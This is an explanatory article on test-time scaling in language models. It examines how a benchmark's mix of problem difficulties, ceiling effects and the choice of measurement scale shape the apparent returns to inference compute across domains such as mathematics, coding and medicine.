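# Task difficulty, benchmark saturation and contamination in cross-domain comparisons of test-time scaling

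## How returns to inference compute are measured and compared across domains

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation to produce. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while answering. Researchers count it in tokens, attempts or arithmetic operations. Test-time scaling is the change in performance as inference compute increases. Researchers measure it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually from a single domain such as mathematics, programming or medicine.

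In late 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that this improves performance on certain mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

The accuracy gained from more inference compute varies widely from one benchmark to another, even for a single model. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI gives results for a model with an effort setting, a number that controls how much the model writes before answering. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times longer on each of eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.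 It rose by 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The gap between the model's gains on Apex and GPQA Diamond does not necessarily mean that extra thinking helps in mathematics but hardly at all in science. The same model gained only 11.5 points on Apex 2025 Shortlist, which is also competition mathematics, and that is closer to its gain on GPQA Diamond than to its gain on Apex. DeepSeek-AI also describes GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench as already saturated, meaning that scores are so near the attainable maximum that there is little left to gain.

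### Ways of spending inference compute

Longer reasoning is the most familiar way to use more inference compute, and most developers now offer it as an effort setting like DeepSeek's. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that the model fits to the task. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the mean cost by 2.5 without improving the result. Between high and extra-high effort, Sol newly solved five Terminal-Bench tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. A reported gain is likewise a net figure, the number of tasks newly solved minus the number lost. The drop is weak evidence that higher effort does harm, because Sun and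 colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and a check with four runs on another benchmark showed such reversals at about the rate that chance would produce.

A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. In revision with feedback, the model reads its earlier attempt, perhaps along with an error message or a note that the answer was wrong, and tries again. In search guided by a verifier, a program or a second model scores candidate answers. Some verifiers score each step of a solution, so the search can drop a bad line of argument early and extend a promising one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared revision and search on school competition problems and found that the better choice depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Their compute-optimal scaling is based on this idea.

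### From a pass rate to a scaling curve

The basic quantity is the pass rate, p, which is the probability that a given model solves a given problem in one attempt. If a model solves a problem in 8 of 40 attempts, its estimated pass rate on that problem is 0.2.

Pass@k, or coverage, is the expected share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. For a single problem and independent attempts, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so

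pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and ten attempts this comes to 65%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows p exactly, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an estimator that avoids it. They draw N attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N include a correct one:

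1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 3, the result is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the estimate p = 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 49%, and that method underestimates the true value on average.

A scaling curve plots performance against inference compute, usually on a logarithmic compute axis, where each tenfold increase has the same width. Brown and colleagues let one model attempt each software repair task in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times. Coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A factor of 250 is about 2.4 tenfold increases, so coverage rose by an average of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's study of seven benchmarks,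 also reports slopes in percentage points per tenfold increase, but measures compute in tokens.

The DeepSeek figures convert the same way. Responses on Apex went from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, a little under half of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the return was about 86 points per tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond it was around 3 or 4 points. The Apex figure is the slope between those two token counts, and the slope will be different beyond them, since a model that starts at 25.3% cannot gain 86 points.

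Comparing such slopes requires each scaling curve to use a fixed set of tasks. At the lower effort setting, DeepSeek's model wrote six times as many tokens per problem on Apex as on AIME 2026, an easier mathematics competition, because Apex problems take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating this effect from inference scaling, since larger tasks take people more effort too.

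Pass@k also calls for caution because it gives credit for any correct attempt, whether or not anyone could have picked it out. On a sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When they had to choose a final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Domains clearly differ in this respect, because code has unit tests and formal proofs have proof checkers, which can pick out correct attempts and so turn coverage into real performance.

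### Three meanings of difficulty

How hard a benchmark is depends on what one means by hard, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem. It can be measured by school grade, competition rating, the time an expert needs, or the share of test-takers who fail. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) has unusually good data on the last measure, with official error rates for 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance examination, which roughly half a million people take each year.

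Model-relative difficulty is based on one particular model's pass rate, and questions with a low pass rate count as hard. Snell and colleagues estimated this rate from 2,048 attempts per question and sorted the questions into five groups. The groups predicted the benefit of extra compute better than human-assigned difficulty labels for the same questions.

Latent difficulty comes from the answers of many models at once. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, places the ability θ of each test-taker and the difficulty b of each question on one scale. In the common two-parameter version,

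probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty the probability is 50%. With a = 1 and ability one unit higher, it is 73%. The scale seems to capture something relevant to compute: in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), abilities estimated on easier questions forecast the scaling curve on harder ones.

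The three measures of difficulty only partly agree. *RIDE* (2025) finds that a human rating of competition problems has a rank correlation of only 0.34 with both the models' error rate and an IRT difficulty fitted to 35 sets of model responses. Even the Korean error rates account for only 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy across questions when the models answer directly, and 18% when they reason first.

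Human and model measures of difficulty can disagree because people slip on long calculations that a model may do reliably, and because a model may have seen a question before, which makes it look easy on any model-based measure. A pass rate also describes only one model, so a problem rated hard can become easy with the next release. Latent difficulty is steadier but depends on which models went into the estimate. Park and colleagues prefer human error rates partly because they exist before anyone runs a model. The IRT scale also has no natural unit, so *BRIDGE* (2026) ties it to the time that people take.

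A model's own pass rate is the obvious predictor of the return to compute, since it is the quantity in the formula, but it does not distinguish between causes of failure. A model may score zero because the problem needs a long derivation or because it never learned a necessary fact. Extra compute might help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second.

### Two readings of a domain difference

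One interpretation is that domains really differ in how far extra thinking can help. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) argue this for factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models on three benchmarks without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain this using information theory. If the answer is an arbitrary fact that the question doesn't imply, such as someone's birthday, longer thinking only reprocesses what the model already holds and cannot add information about the answer. Mathematics differs because the answer to a well-posed problem follows from the question.

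The argument is right that what a model has stored sets a limit, but models store much that they cannot recall on demand. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by asking models to complete a fact in its original Wikipedia context and then asking about it in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

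Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning raises pass@k even on simple one-step factual questions. Some of that gain does not depend on what the reasoning contains. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated over and over, accuracy on one benchmark still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues compare thinking with no thinking, while Zhao, Hooi and Ng mostly compare more thinking with less, and accept that turning thinking on can help. Accuracy on factual questions probably rises early and then levels off as thinking increases. This pattern still differs from the one in competition mathematics, but by less than the claim that "thinking does not help with facts" implies.

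On the other reading, all domains could share one curve, with the model at a different point on it in each. Zhilin Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that returns are low when the model's base skill is too weak, high in the middle, and low again near saturation. Gains in pass@k follow the same pattern. Going from one attempt to ten adds 0.9 percentage points at a single-attempt pass rate of 0.001, 55 points at 0.1, and 5 points at 0.95.

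Zhao describes the three regimes qualitatively and does not fit them to data, but they match several odd results. Park and colleagues report that reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.1 points on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, and by 75.6 points on the Korean mathematics examination. They attribute part of this gap to the model's starting scores, which were 75.3% on MathVista and 11.1% on the Korean examination.

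Brown and colleagues gave the small Pythia models 10,000 attempts per problem. One of them rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, but every Pythia model stayed at zero on the programming problems of CodeContests. Gemma-2B, a model from another family, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same programming problems, so the Pythia results alone would wrongly suggest that repeated attempts do not help with programming.

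*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two software tasks on which Claude Opus 5 earned full marks at all five effort settings. On one of them, cost rose 2.7-fold between low and high effort. Because the scores were already at the maximum at the lowest setting, they don't show whether more reasoning helps with software tasks.

However, position on a curve cannot fully explain the returns to higher effort. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical apparatus. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another, Gemini, from 15.5% to 8.0%. The three regimes can account for a weak model gaining nothing, but not for its score falling by nearly half.

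What a cap on inference compute would do to models' capabilities depends on which reading is right. If returns really differ by domain, a cap would limit any model's performance in mathematics and coding but have little effect on its factual knowledge. If models are only at different points on the same curve, the domains that a cap limits will change as models improve.

### Difficulty as a confounder

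The second reading treats difficulty as a confounder: a factor that differs between the groups under comparison and also affects the outcome, so that its effect passes for theirs. Two paths lead to the measured return:

- domain → measured return
- benchmark choice → difficulty mix → measured return

A benchmark's difficulty mix is the distribution of its problems over levels of difficulty. A researcher who compares returns to inference compute in mathematics and science wants to measure the effect of the domain itself. But the comparison needs one benchmark for each domain, and nothing ensures that the two benchmarks have the same difficulty mix. The measured slopes therefore combine the effect of the domain with the effect of the difficulty mix.

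The natural remedy is to compare problems of equal difficulty across domains and see whether the gap remains. With repeated attempts and a perfect checker, the gap must disappear, because pass@k depends only on p, the pass rate on a single attempt. Two problems with the same p have the same curve in any domain, so domains differ in coverage only if their mixes of pass rates differ. Outside this case, the domain itself can affect how much the pass rate rises with longer reasoning or revision, and whether right answers can be distinguished from wrong ones.

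## How a benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems shapes its scaling curve

With repeated attempts and a perfect checker, a benchmark's scaling curve is the average of its problems' curves, and each problem's curve depends only on its pass rate p. The effect of the difficulty mix can therefore be calculated from the pass rates, and it is large enough to make domains that follow the same scaling law look very different.

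### What one more attempt adds

After k attempts at a problem, one more makes a difference only if the first k fail and the new one succeeds, so it adds

p(1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then after k attempts, one more raises the chance that it has solved the problem by p(1 − p)^k. This gain is small on very hard problems, where the new attempt will probably fail too, and on very easy ones, where an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded. The derivative with respect to p is (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − (k + 1)p), which reaches zero at p = 1/(k + 1), where the next attempt adds the most. A second attempt therefore adds the most at p = 0.5, where it adds 25 percentage points, while a tenth adds the most at p = 0.1, where it adds only 3.9 points. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses this formula to divide a budget of attempts among problems,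 but the formula also explains why benchmarks respond so differently to the same increase in compute.

If each attempt independently solves a problem with probability p, going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of at least one success by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^10. The gain is 9 percentage points at p = 0.01, 50 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. It peaks at about 70 points near p = 0.23 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

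With larger budgets, the gain peaks on harder problems. Going from 10 to 100 attempts helps most on problems with a pass rate of about 0.025, and going from 100 to 1,000 helps most on those with a pass rate of about 0.0026. The maximum gain stays at 70 points, so no benchmark can gain more than that from a tenfold increase in independent attempts.

On a logarithmic compute axis, hard problems all have nearly the same S-shaped curve, shifted sideways. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 is about as likely to be solved within 1,000 attempts as a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 is within 100. A benchmark's curve therefore rises steeply at k attempts if many of its problems have pass rates near 1/k, and is flat there if few do.

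An even spread of problems over orders of magnitude of difficulty also explains the nearly straight lines that Brown and colleagues found when they plotted coverage for Llama-3 and Gemma models against the number of attempts on a log scale. If a benchmark's pass rates are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 down to 1 in 10,000, each tenfold increase up to 1,000 attempts adds between 21 and 25 percentage points of coverage.

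### Three imaginary domains

The table shows the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts in three hypothetical domains. The domains follow the same law and differ only in their mix of problems.

| Domain | Mix of pass rates | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% at 0.9, 20% at 0.1 | 74.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| B | 20% at 0.9, 80% at 0.1 | 26.0% | 72.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
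| C | 20% at 0.9, 80% at 0.001 | 18.1% | 20.8% | 27.6% | 70.6% |

From 1 attempt to 10, domain A gains 19 points, B gains 46 and C gains 3. A problem with a 0.9 chance of being solved on each attempt gains 10 points, one with a 0.1 chance gains 55, and one with a 0.001 chance gains 0.9. In B, 20% of problems are at 0.9 and 80% are at 0.1, so its gain is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 55.1, or about 46.

The ranking of the domains by how much they gain from extra compute depends on the range of compute tested. Someone who saw only the first two columns of scores would probably conclude that extra compute works well in B and hardly at all in C. But from 100 attempts to 1,000, C gains 43 points and the other two gain nothing, because their scores are already at the maximum.

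Matching benchmarks on their starting scores does not solve the problem either. B and C start only 8 points apart. A domain where every problem had p = 0.26 would start at exactly B's score but reach 95% with ten attempts, against B's 72%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for a given average pass rate, coverage from repeated attempts is lower when pass rates vary more between problems.

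Real benchmarks differ about as much as the imaginary ones. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. For one model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, going from 16 attempts to 1,000 changed coverage as follows:

- on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 99.2% to 99.8%
- on the competition mathematics of MATH, from 80.7% to 96.9%
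- on the programming problems of CodeContests, from 15.8% to 28.7%

The scaling curves for the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, differ far more than those for MATH and CodeContests. Pass rates on individual problems explain the difference. More than a fifth of the model's attempts succeeded on every GSM8K problem but one, so 16 attempts per problem were enough to solve nearly all of them. On CodeContests, the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 attempts each, which holds the average down at any realistic budget.

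Coverage on the other 53 CodeContests problems rose from about 42% to 76%, a gain of 34 points. That figure somewhat overstates the gain for programming, since it leaves out the problems the model failed. Still, the benchmark's 13-point gain is an average over one group of problems where more attempts help a lot and a larger group where they don't help at all.

### Why the average follows a power law

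Brown and colleagues modeled the negative logarithm of coverage as a power law in the number of attempts k, a × k^(−b). When coverage is close to 100%, the negative logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The formula fit most models and tasks well, which is surprising because failures on a single problem don't follow a power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law.

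In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each one fell exponentially with the number of attempts, even though the benchmark average followed a power law. The difference comes from problems with pass rates near zero. As attempts increase, the model solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones.

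Their theorem concerns the density f(p), which describes how the benchmark's problems are distributed over pass rates. If, near p = 0,

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1)

for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

1 − pass@k ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant factor once b is fixed. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: a benchmark whose failures follow a power law with exponent b must have this density near zero.

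After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with pass rates well above 1/k and failed those with pass rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with pass rates below 1/k. Under the assumed density, that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is the power law. A small b means that many problems have pass rates close to zero, so the unsolved share falls slowly as k grows.

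If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9.1% of problems unsolved, and 100 leave 1%. If no problem has a pass rate below 0.2, the unsolved share does not follow a power law, and practically no problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states that the decline either follows a power law or is faster than any power law, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law separately in a study of how to allocate a fixed budget.

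The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, makes the result concrete. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero its density behaves like p^(α−1), so the exponent is simply α:

1 − pass@k ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α).

Suppose one benchmark has α = 3 and β = 7 and another has α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. A single attempt scores 30% on both, so a researcher couldn't tell from those scores that the benchmarks scale differently. Ten attempts solve 91% of the problems on the first benchmark and 62% on the second. After 100 attempts, the solved shares are 99.96% and 81%.

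Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated exponents for seven of the Pythia models on the same 128 problems. The exponent rose from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Their fitted curves imply that, with 10,000 attempts, the smallest model would reach about 26% coverage and the largest about 87%. The exponent therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

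These exponents warrant some caution for the smallest models, because the theorem describes how coverage approaches 100%, and a model that still fails three quarters of the problems is far from that. The better evidence for the exponents is the close agreement between Schaeffer and colleagues' two estimates, one from the coverage curve and the other from the distribution of single-attempt pass rates.

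They offer two conjectures about why pass rates have this shape: benchmark designers deliberately include problems over a range of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results that form neat laws. If either is right, the slope of a scaling curve depends partly on how people choose test questions.

### What a short run of attempts cannot show

Schaeffer and colleagues propose measuring a few attempts per problem, fitting a distribution to the pass rates, and extrapolating from it. On synthetic data, this recovered the exponent with far less compute than fitting the curve directly. Singh and Singh show how much the method depends on choosing the right family of distributions.

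Even with an unlimited number of problems, n attempts per problem provably do not, in general, determine coverage beyond n attempts or the exponent of the power law. For example, a model that solves one problem with probability 0.001 per attempt and another with probability 0.00001 will usually fail all 16 of 16 attempts at each. More problems of the same kind give a more precise count of such failures, but only more attempts per problem can distinguish the two cases.

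The resulting uncertainty can be large. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the results of 16 attempts per problem are compatible with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the actual figure was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrinks to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

Fitting a Beta distribution appears to remove the uncertainty, but the resulting estimate is sometimes wrong. On GSM8K, a fit based on 64 attempts predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the comparable estimate from the full data was about 0.2%. The benchmark has one problem that is much harder than all the others, and a smooth curve fitted mainly to easy problems doesn't account for it.

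In comparisons between domains, a flat curve over a few attempts is therefore ambiguous. The model may have a small chance of solving the remaining problems, as in domain C, or no chance at all.

### A benchmark as a measure over difficulty

Longer reasoning has no formula like 1 − (1 − p)^k, but a benchmark score is still an average over problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, build a general theory on this. They place each question at a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and write s(z) for a model's expected score on questions of that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

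S = ∫ s(z) dν(z),

where ν is the difficulty mix, with each of the n questions contributing a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty.

The difference between two models' benchmark scores is the same integral applied to Δ(z), the gap between their scores at difficulty z. When we compare one model at two effort settings, Δ(z) is the return to compute at difficulty z. A hump-shaped return gives different totals for different mixes of difficulty, as it did for the three imaginary domains.

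Sun, Yu and colleagues bound the size of this effect. Let W be the average distance that one would have to move questions along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into some target mix. Mathematicians call it the 1-Wasserstein distance. Let L be the steepest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty. Then

|difference on the benchmark − difference under the target mix| ≤ L × W.

For example, if the return to compute changes by at most 10 points for every 0.1 of difficulty, then L = 1, and the return measured on a benchmark with W = 0.16 can differ from the return under the target mix by up to 16 points. The same inequality applies to two benchmarks with a common difficulty scale. If two domains have identical returns at every difficulty, their measured returns can differ by at most L times the distance between their mixes, so a larger gap must have another cause. Researchers rarely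 know L, and it may be large where returns change sharply with difficulty.

Sun, Yu and colleagues measured W, the distance between a benchmark's mix of difficulties and an even spread, for 25 benchmarks in seven domains. They estimated the difficulties with item response theory. They defend the even spread as a neutral default because it is the only mix that protects against the worst case when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ. Ten benchmarks had a W of 0.10 or more. The table shows five of the 25.

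| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | Distance from an even mix | Largest gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| AIME 2026 | mathematics | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| MedQA | medicine | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| ScienceQA | science | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |

AIME 2024 and 2025 have values of 0.077 and 0.079, close to the 2026 figure. By this measure, MATH-500 is more like the medical questions of MedQA than like AIME, and AIME is like GPQA Diamond. Two benchmarks from the same domain can differ in their mix of easy and hard problems as much as two from different domains.

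These numbers don't show which benchmark is harder, because Sun, Yu and colleagues rescale difficulty within each benchmark, from 0 for its easiest question to 1 for its hardest. A difficulty of 0.5 on MATH-500 is therefore not the same as 0.5 on AIME. The distance also has no direction, so two benchmarks with the same W could have their questions concentrated at opposite ends of the scale. An uneven mix isn't a flaw if it suits the benchmark's purpose. An exam for doctors, for example, might reasonably consist mostly of questions that a competent doctor can answer.

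Small benchmarks can also have wide gaps between the difficulties of their problems, which the last column of the table measures. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the five widest gaps add up to about half of the difficulty scale. If extra reasoning helps mainly on problems whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, the score may not change. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that repeated runs cannot guarantee that an improvement will be detected if it is confined to a range of difficulty narrower than the widest gap.

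### When the model has to choose one answer

When no checker is available, a common method is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. Its scaling curve depends on more than the pass rate.

Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote among 11 attempts is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is already 99.6% with 11 attempts. More compute therefore makes the vote less accurate while coverage approaches 100%.

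Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. Accuracy falls towards zero on questions where that answer is wrong, so accuracy on the whole benchmark converges to the share of questions where it is correct.

On real data, they find a wide gap between the coverage and voting curves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 77% of GSM8K right with one attempt. Its coverage reaches 100% with many attempts, but voting levels off at 87%. On MATH-500, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gets about 27% right with one attempt, and its coverage reaches 88% with 256 attempts. Voting levels off at 45%, and most of that gain comes within the first 64 attempts.

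A correct answer can win a vote without a majority. On MATH-500, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%, because the wrong answers were scattered over many values. Two benchmarks with identical pass rates can therefore have different voting curves if wrong answers cluster on a common mistake in only one of them. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes a related problem with a sampling method that favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability. The method raised the total probability of correct answers, but it raised the probability of the leading wrong answer even more.

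Question format also affects how well voting works. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a correct answer with a pass rate below 25% cannot be the most common answer, because at least one wrong option must be more frequent. On an open numerical question, a correct answer with a pass rate of 10% can be the most common if the errors are spread across enough different answers. Many medical and science benchmarks are multiple-choice and most competition mathematics is not, so voting could look more effective in mathematics because of the question format rather than the subject.

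### Where the law stops applying

The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is a good approximation for a single model with a fixed prompt and sampling settings. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of 256 attempts on the same problems and found almost no variation in a problem's success rate beyond sampling noise. The variation between sessions produced a correlation between attempts of about 0.0007, where 1 would mean that attempts always succeed or fail together.

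Attempts are not independent when a model reads its earlier ones and revises them. The formula also does not describe what happens inside one long chain of reasoning. Bae points out that an attempt can be a long chain, provided that separate runs are independent. The formula then predicts the benefit of running several such chains from the model's pass rate p on them. Letting each chain grow longer changes p by an amount the formula does not predict.

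Results from the previous section show that longer reasoning can do better or worse than repeated independent attempts. On MathArena Apex, three independent attempts by DeepSeek's model at the lower effort setting would have used about as many tokens as one at the higher setting. Even with a perfect checker, they would have solved at most 1 − (1 − 0.253)^3, or 58%, of the problems, and fewer if pass rates varied between problems. One attempt at the higher setting solved 65.6%. This modest margin suggests that longer reasoning helped in a way that repetition could not. On CaveBench, higher effort lowered Gemini's score, whereas additional independent attempts can never reduce coverage. When a model reasons for longer, the difficulty mix still determines how much each level of difficulty counts towards the overall result, but researchers have to measure the effect at each level.

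## Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the same improvement in a model changes the score less near either end than in the middle. Two domains can therefore show very different returns to inference compute even if the model has improved equally in both. A difference in returns on one scale can also disappear on another.

### Equal improvements and unequal gains

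Percentage points are the usual scale, and log-odds are a common alternative. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They equal 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −3.9 at 2%, and they have no upper or lower limit. Item response theory uses this scale. When a = 1 in its formula, one more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question.

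Suppose a model scores 50%, 90% and 2% in three domains, and extra compute adds 1 to its log-odds of a correct answer in each. Its scores rise to 73%, 96% and 5%. The gains are 23, 6 and 3 percentage points, so compute seems to help about seven times as much in the first domain as in the third.

A researcher could also report the share of errors that extra compute removes. In this example it removes 46% of the errors in the first domain, 61% in the second and 3% in the third, which puts the second domain ahead. With slightly different scores, a different domain comes first on each scale:

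| Domain | Score before | Score after | Percentage points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 20 | 40% | 0.85 |
| B | 90% | 96% | 6 | 60% | 0.98 |
| C | 2% | 7% | 5 | 5% | 1.31 |

The ranking also changes in real data. In the Llama-3-70B-Instruct results that Singh and Singh reanalysed, going from 16 attempts to 1,000 added 12.9 points of coverage on CodeContests and only 0.6 on GSM8K. In log-odds, the gain was about 0.8 on CodeContests and 1.4 on GSM8K. This doesn't make log-odds the better scale here, because nearly all of the GSM8K gain comes from its one very hard problem, and log-odds greatly magnify small changes in scores close to 100%.

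Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, illustrate the choice of scale with simulated data on a company's mentoring programme, which lowers the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in relative terms (a 76% reduction against 30%) and in log-odds.

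They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible needs percentage points. If it expects the high quitting rate on site to be temporary, log-odds are a better guide. For language models, percentage points similarly show how many more tasks of the kind tested a model would solve with extra compute. Log-odds are more useful for predicting the gain on easier or harder tasks, as long as the improvement is about constant on that scale.

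### Differences that a change of scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. "Extra compute helps more in mathematics than in medicine" describes an interaction between compute and domain. Experimental psychologists have long known that some interactions exist only on a particular measurement scale.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall declines in both conditions, but more in one, which does not by itself show that people forget faster in that condition. The experimenter wants to know about the quality of the information in memory but has measured the probability of a correct response. Theories usually specify only that better information makes a correct response more likely.

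Loftus drew four curves that fit this assumption. For the same recall data, two of them show information declining faster in the condition where recall fell more, one shows it declining at the same rate in both conditions, and one shows it declining more slowly where recall fell more.

A crossover interaction, in which the order of the conditions reverses, survives every increasing transformation of the scale, because such transformations can change the distances between scores but not their order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call crossovers nonremovable, and call an interaction removable if some increasing transformation removes it. They examined 66 statistically significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable.

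By this test, a larger gain in mathematics than in medicine is removable if extra compute raises both scores and the same domain has the higher score before and after. Comparisons between domains are harder to interpret than Loftus's experiment, where all the scores come from the same kind of test, because two benchmarks contain different questions and each may have its own curve connecting ability to score. Suppose extra compute raises a model from 30% to 70% on a mathematics benchmark and from 50% to 55% on a medical one. This is a crossover, so no increasing transformation applied to both scores alike can remove it. The same improvement in ability could still produce both results if many of the mathematics questions were slightly too hard for the model before the extra compute and few of the medical ones were.

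An increasing transformation of the scores can change the size of an effect but not its direction. Even if each benchmark is transformed separately, an interaction between domain and compute therefore remains when more compute raises scores in one domain and lowers them in the other. On CaveBench, higher effort helped Sol and hurt Gemini, which is the same pattern across models instead of domains.

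If performance rises in one domain and stays completely flat in another, that difference would also remain under any change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues class such cases as borderline, because a researcher has to show that the effect is zero, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that. They warn in particular about conditions that are too hard or too easy. When performance is at chance or at the ceiling, a test can hardly detect small differences, so a flat line there is weak evidence that nothing changed.

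Loftus shows that if the curve flattens towards the top, a larger gain from a higher starting score implies a larger underlying improvement. A rise from 70% to 85% would then be a bigger improvement than one from 60% to 65%, provided both benchmarks share the curve. With an S-shaped curve, which flattens at both ends, this inference is not generally valid, and only crossovers can be interpreted safely.

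### Why the real ceiling is often below 100%

A perfect model would score below 100% on a benchmark with wrong answers in its key, ambiguous questions, or a grader that rejects some correct answers. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, shows how common such errors can be even in a carefully made test.

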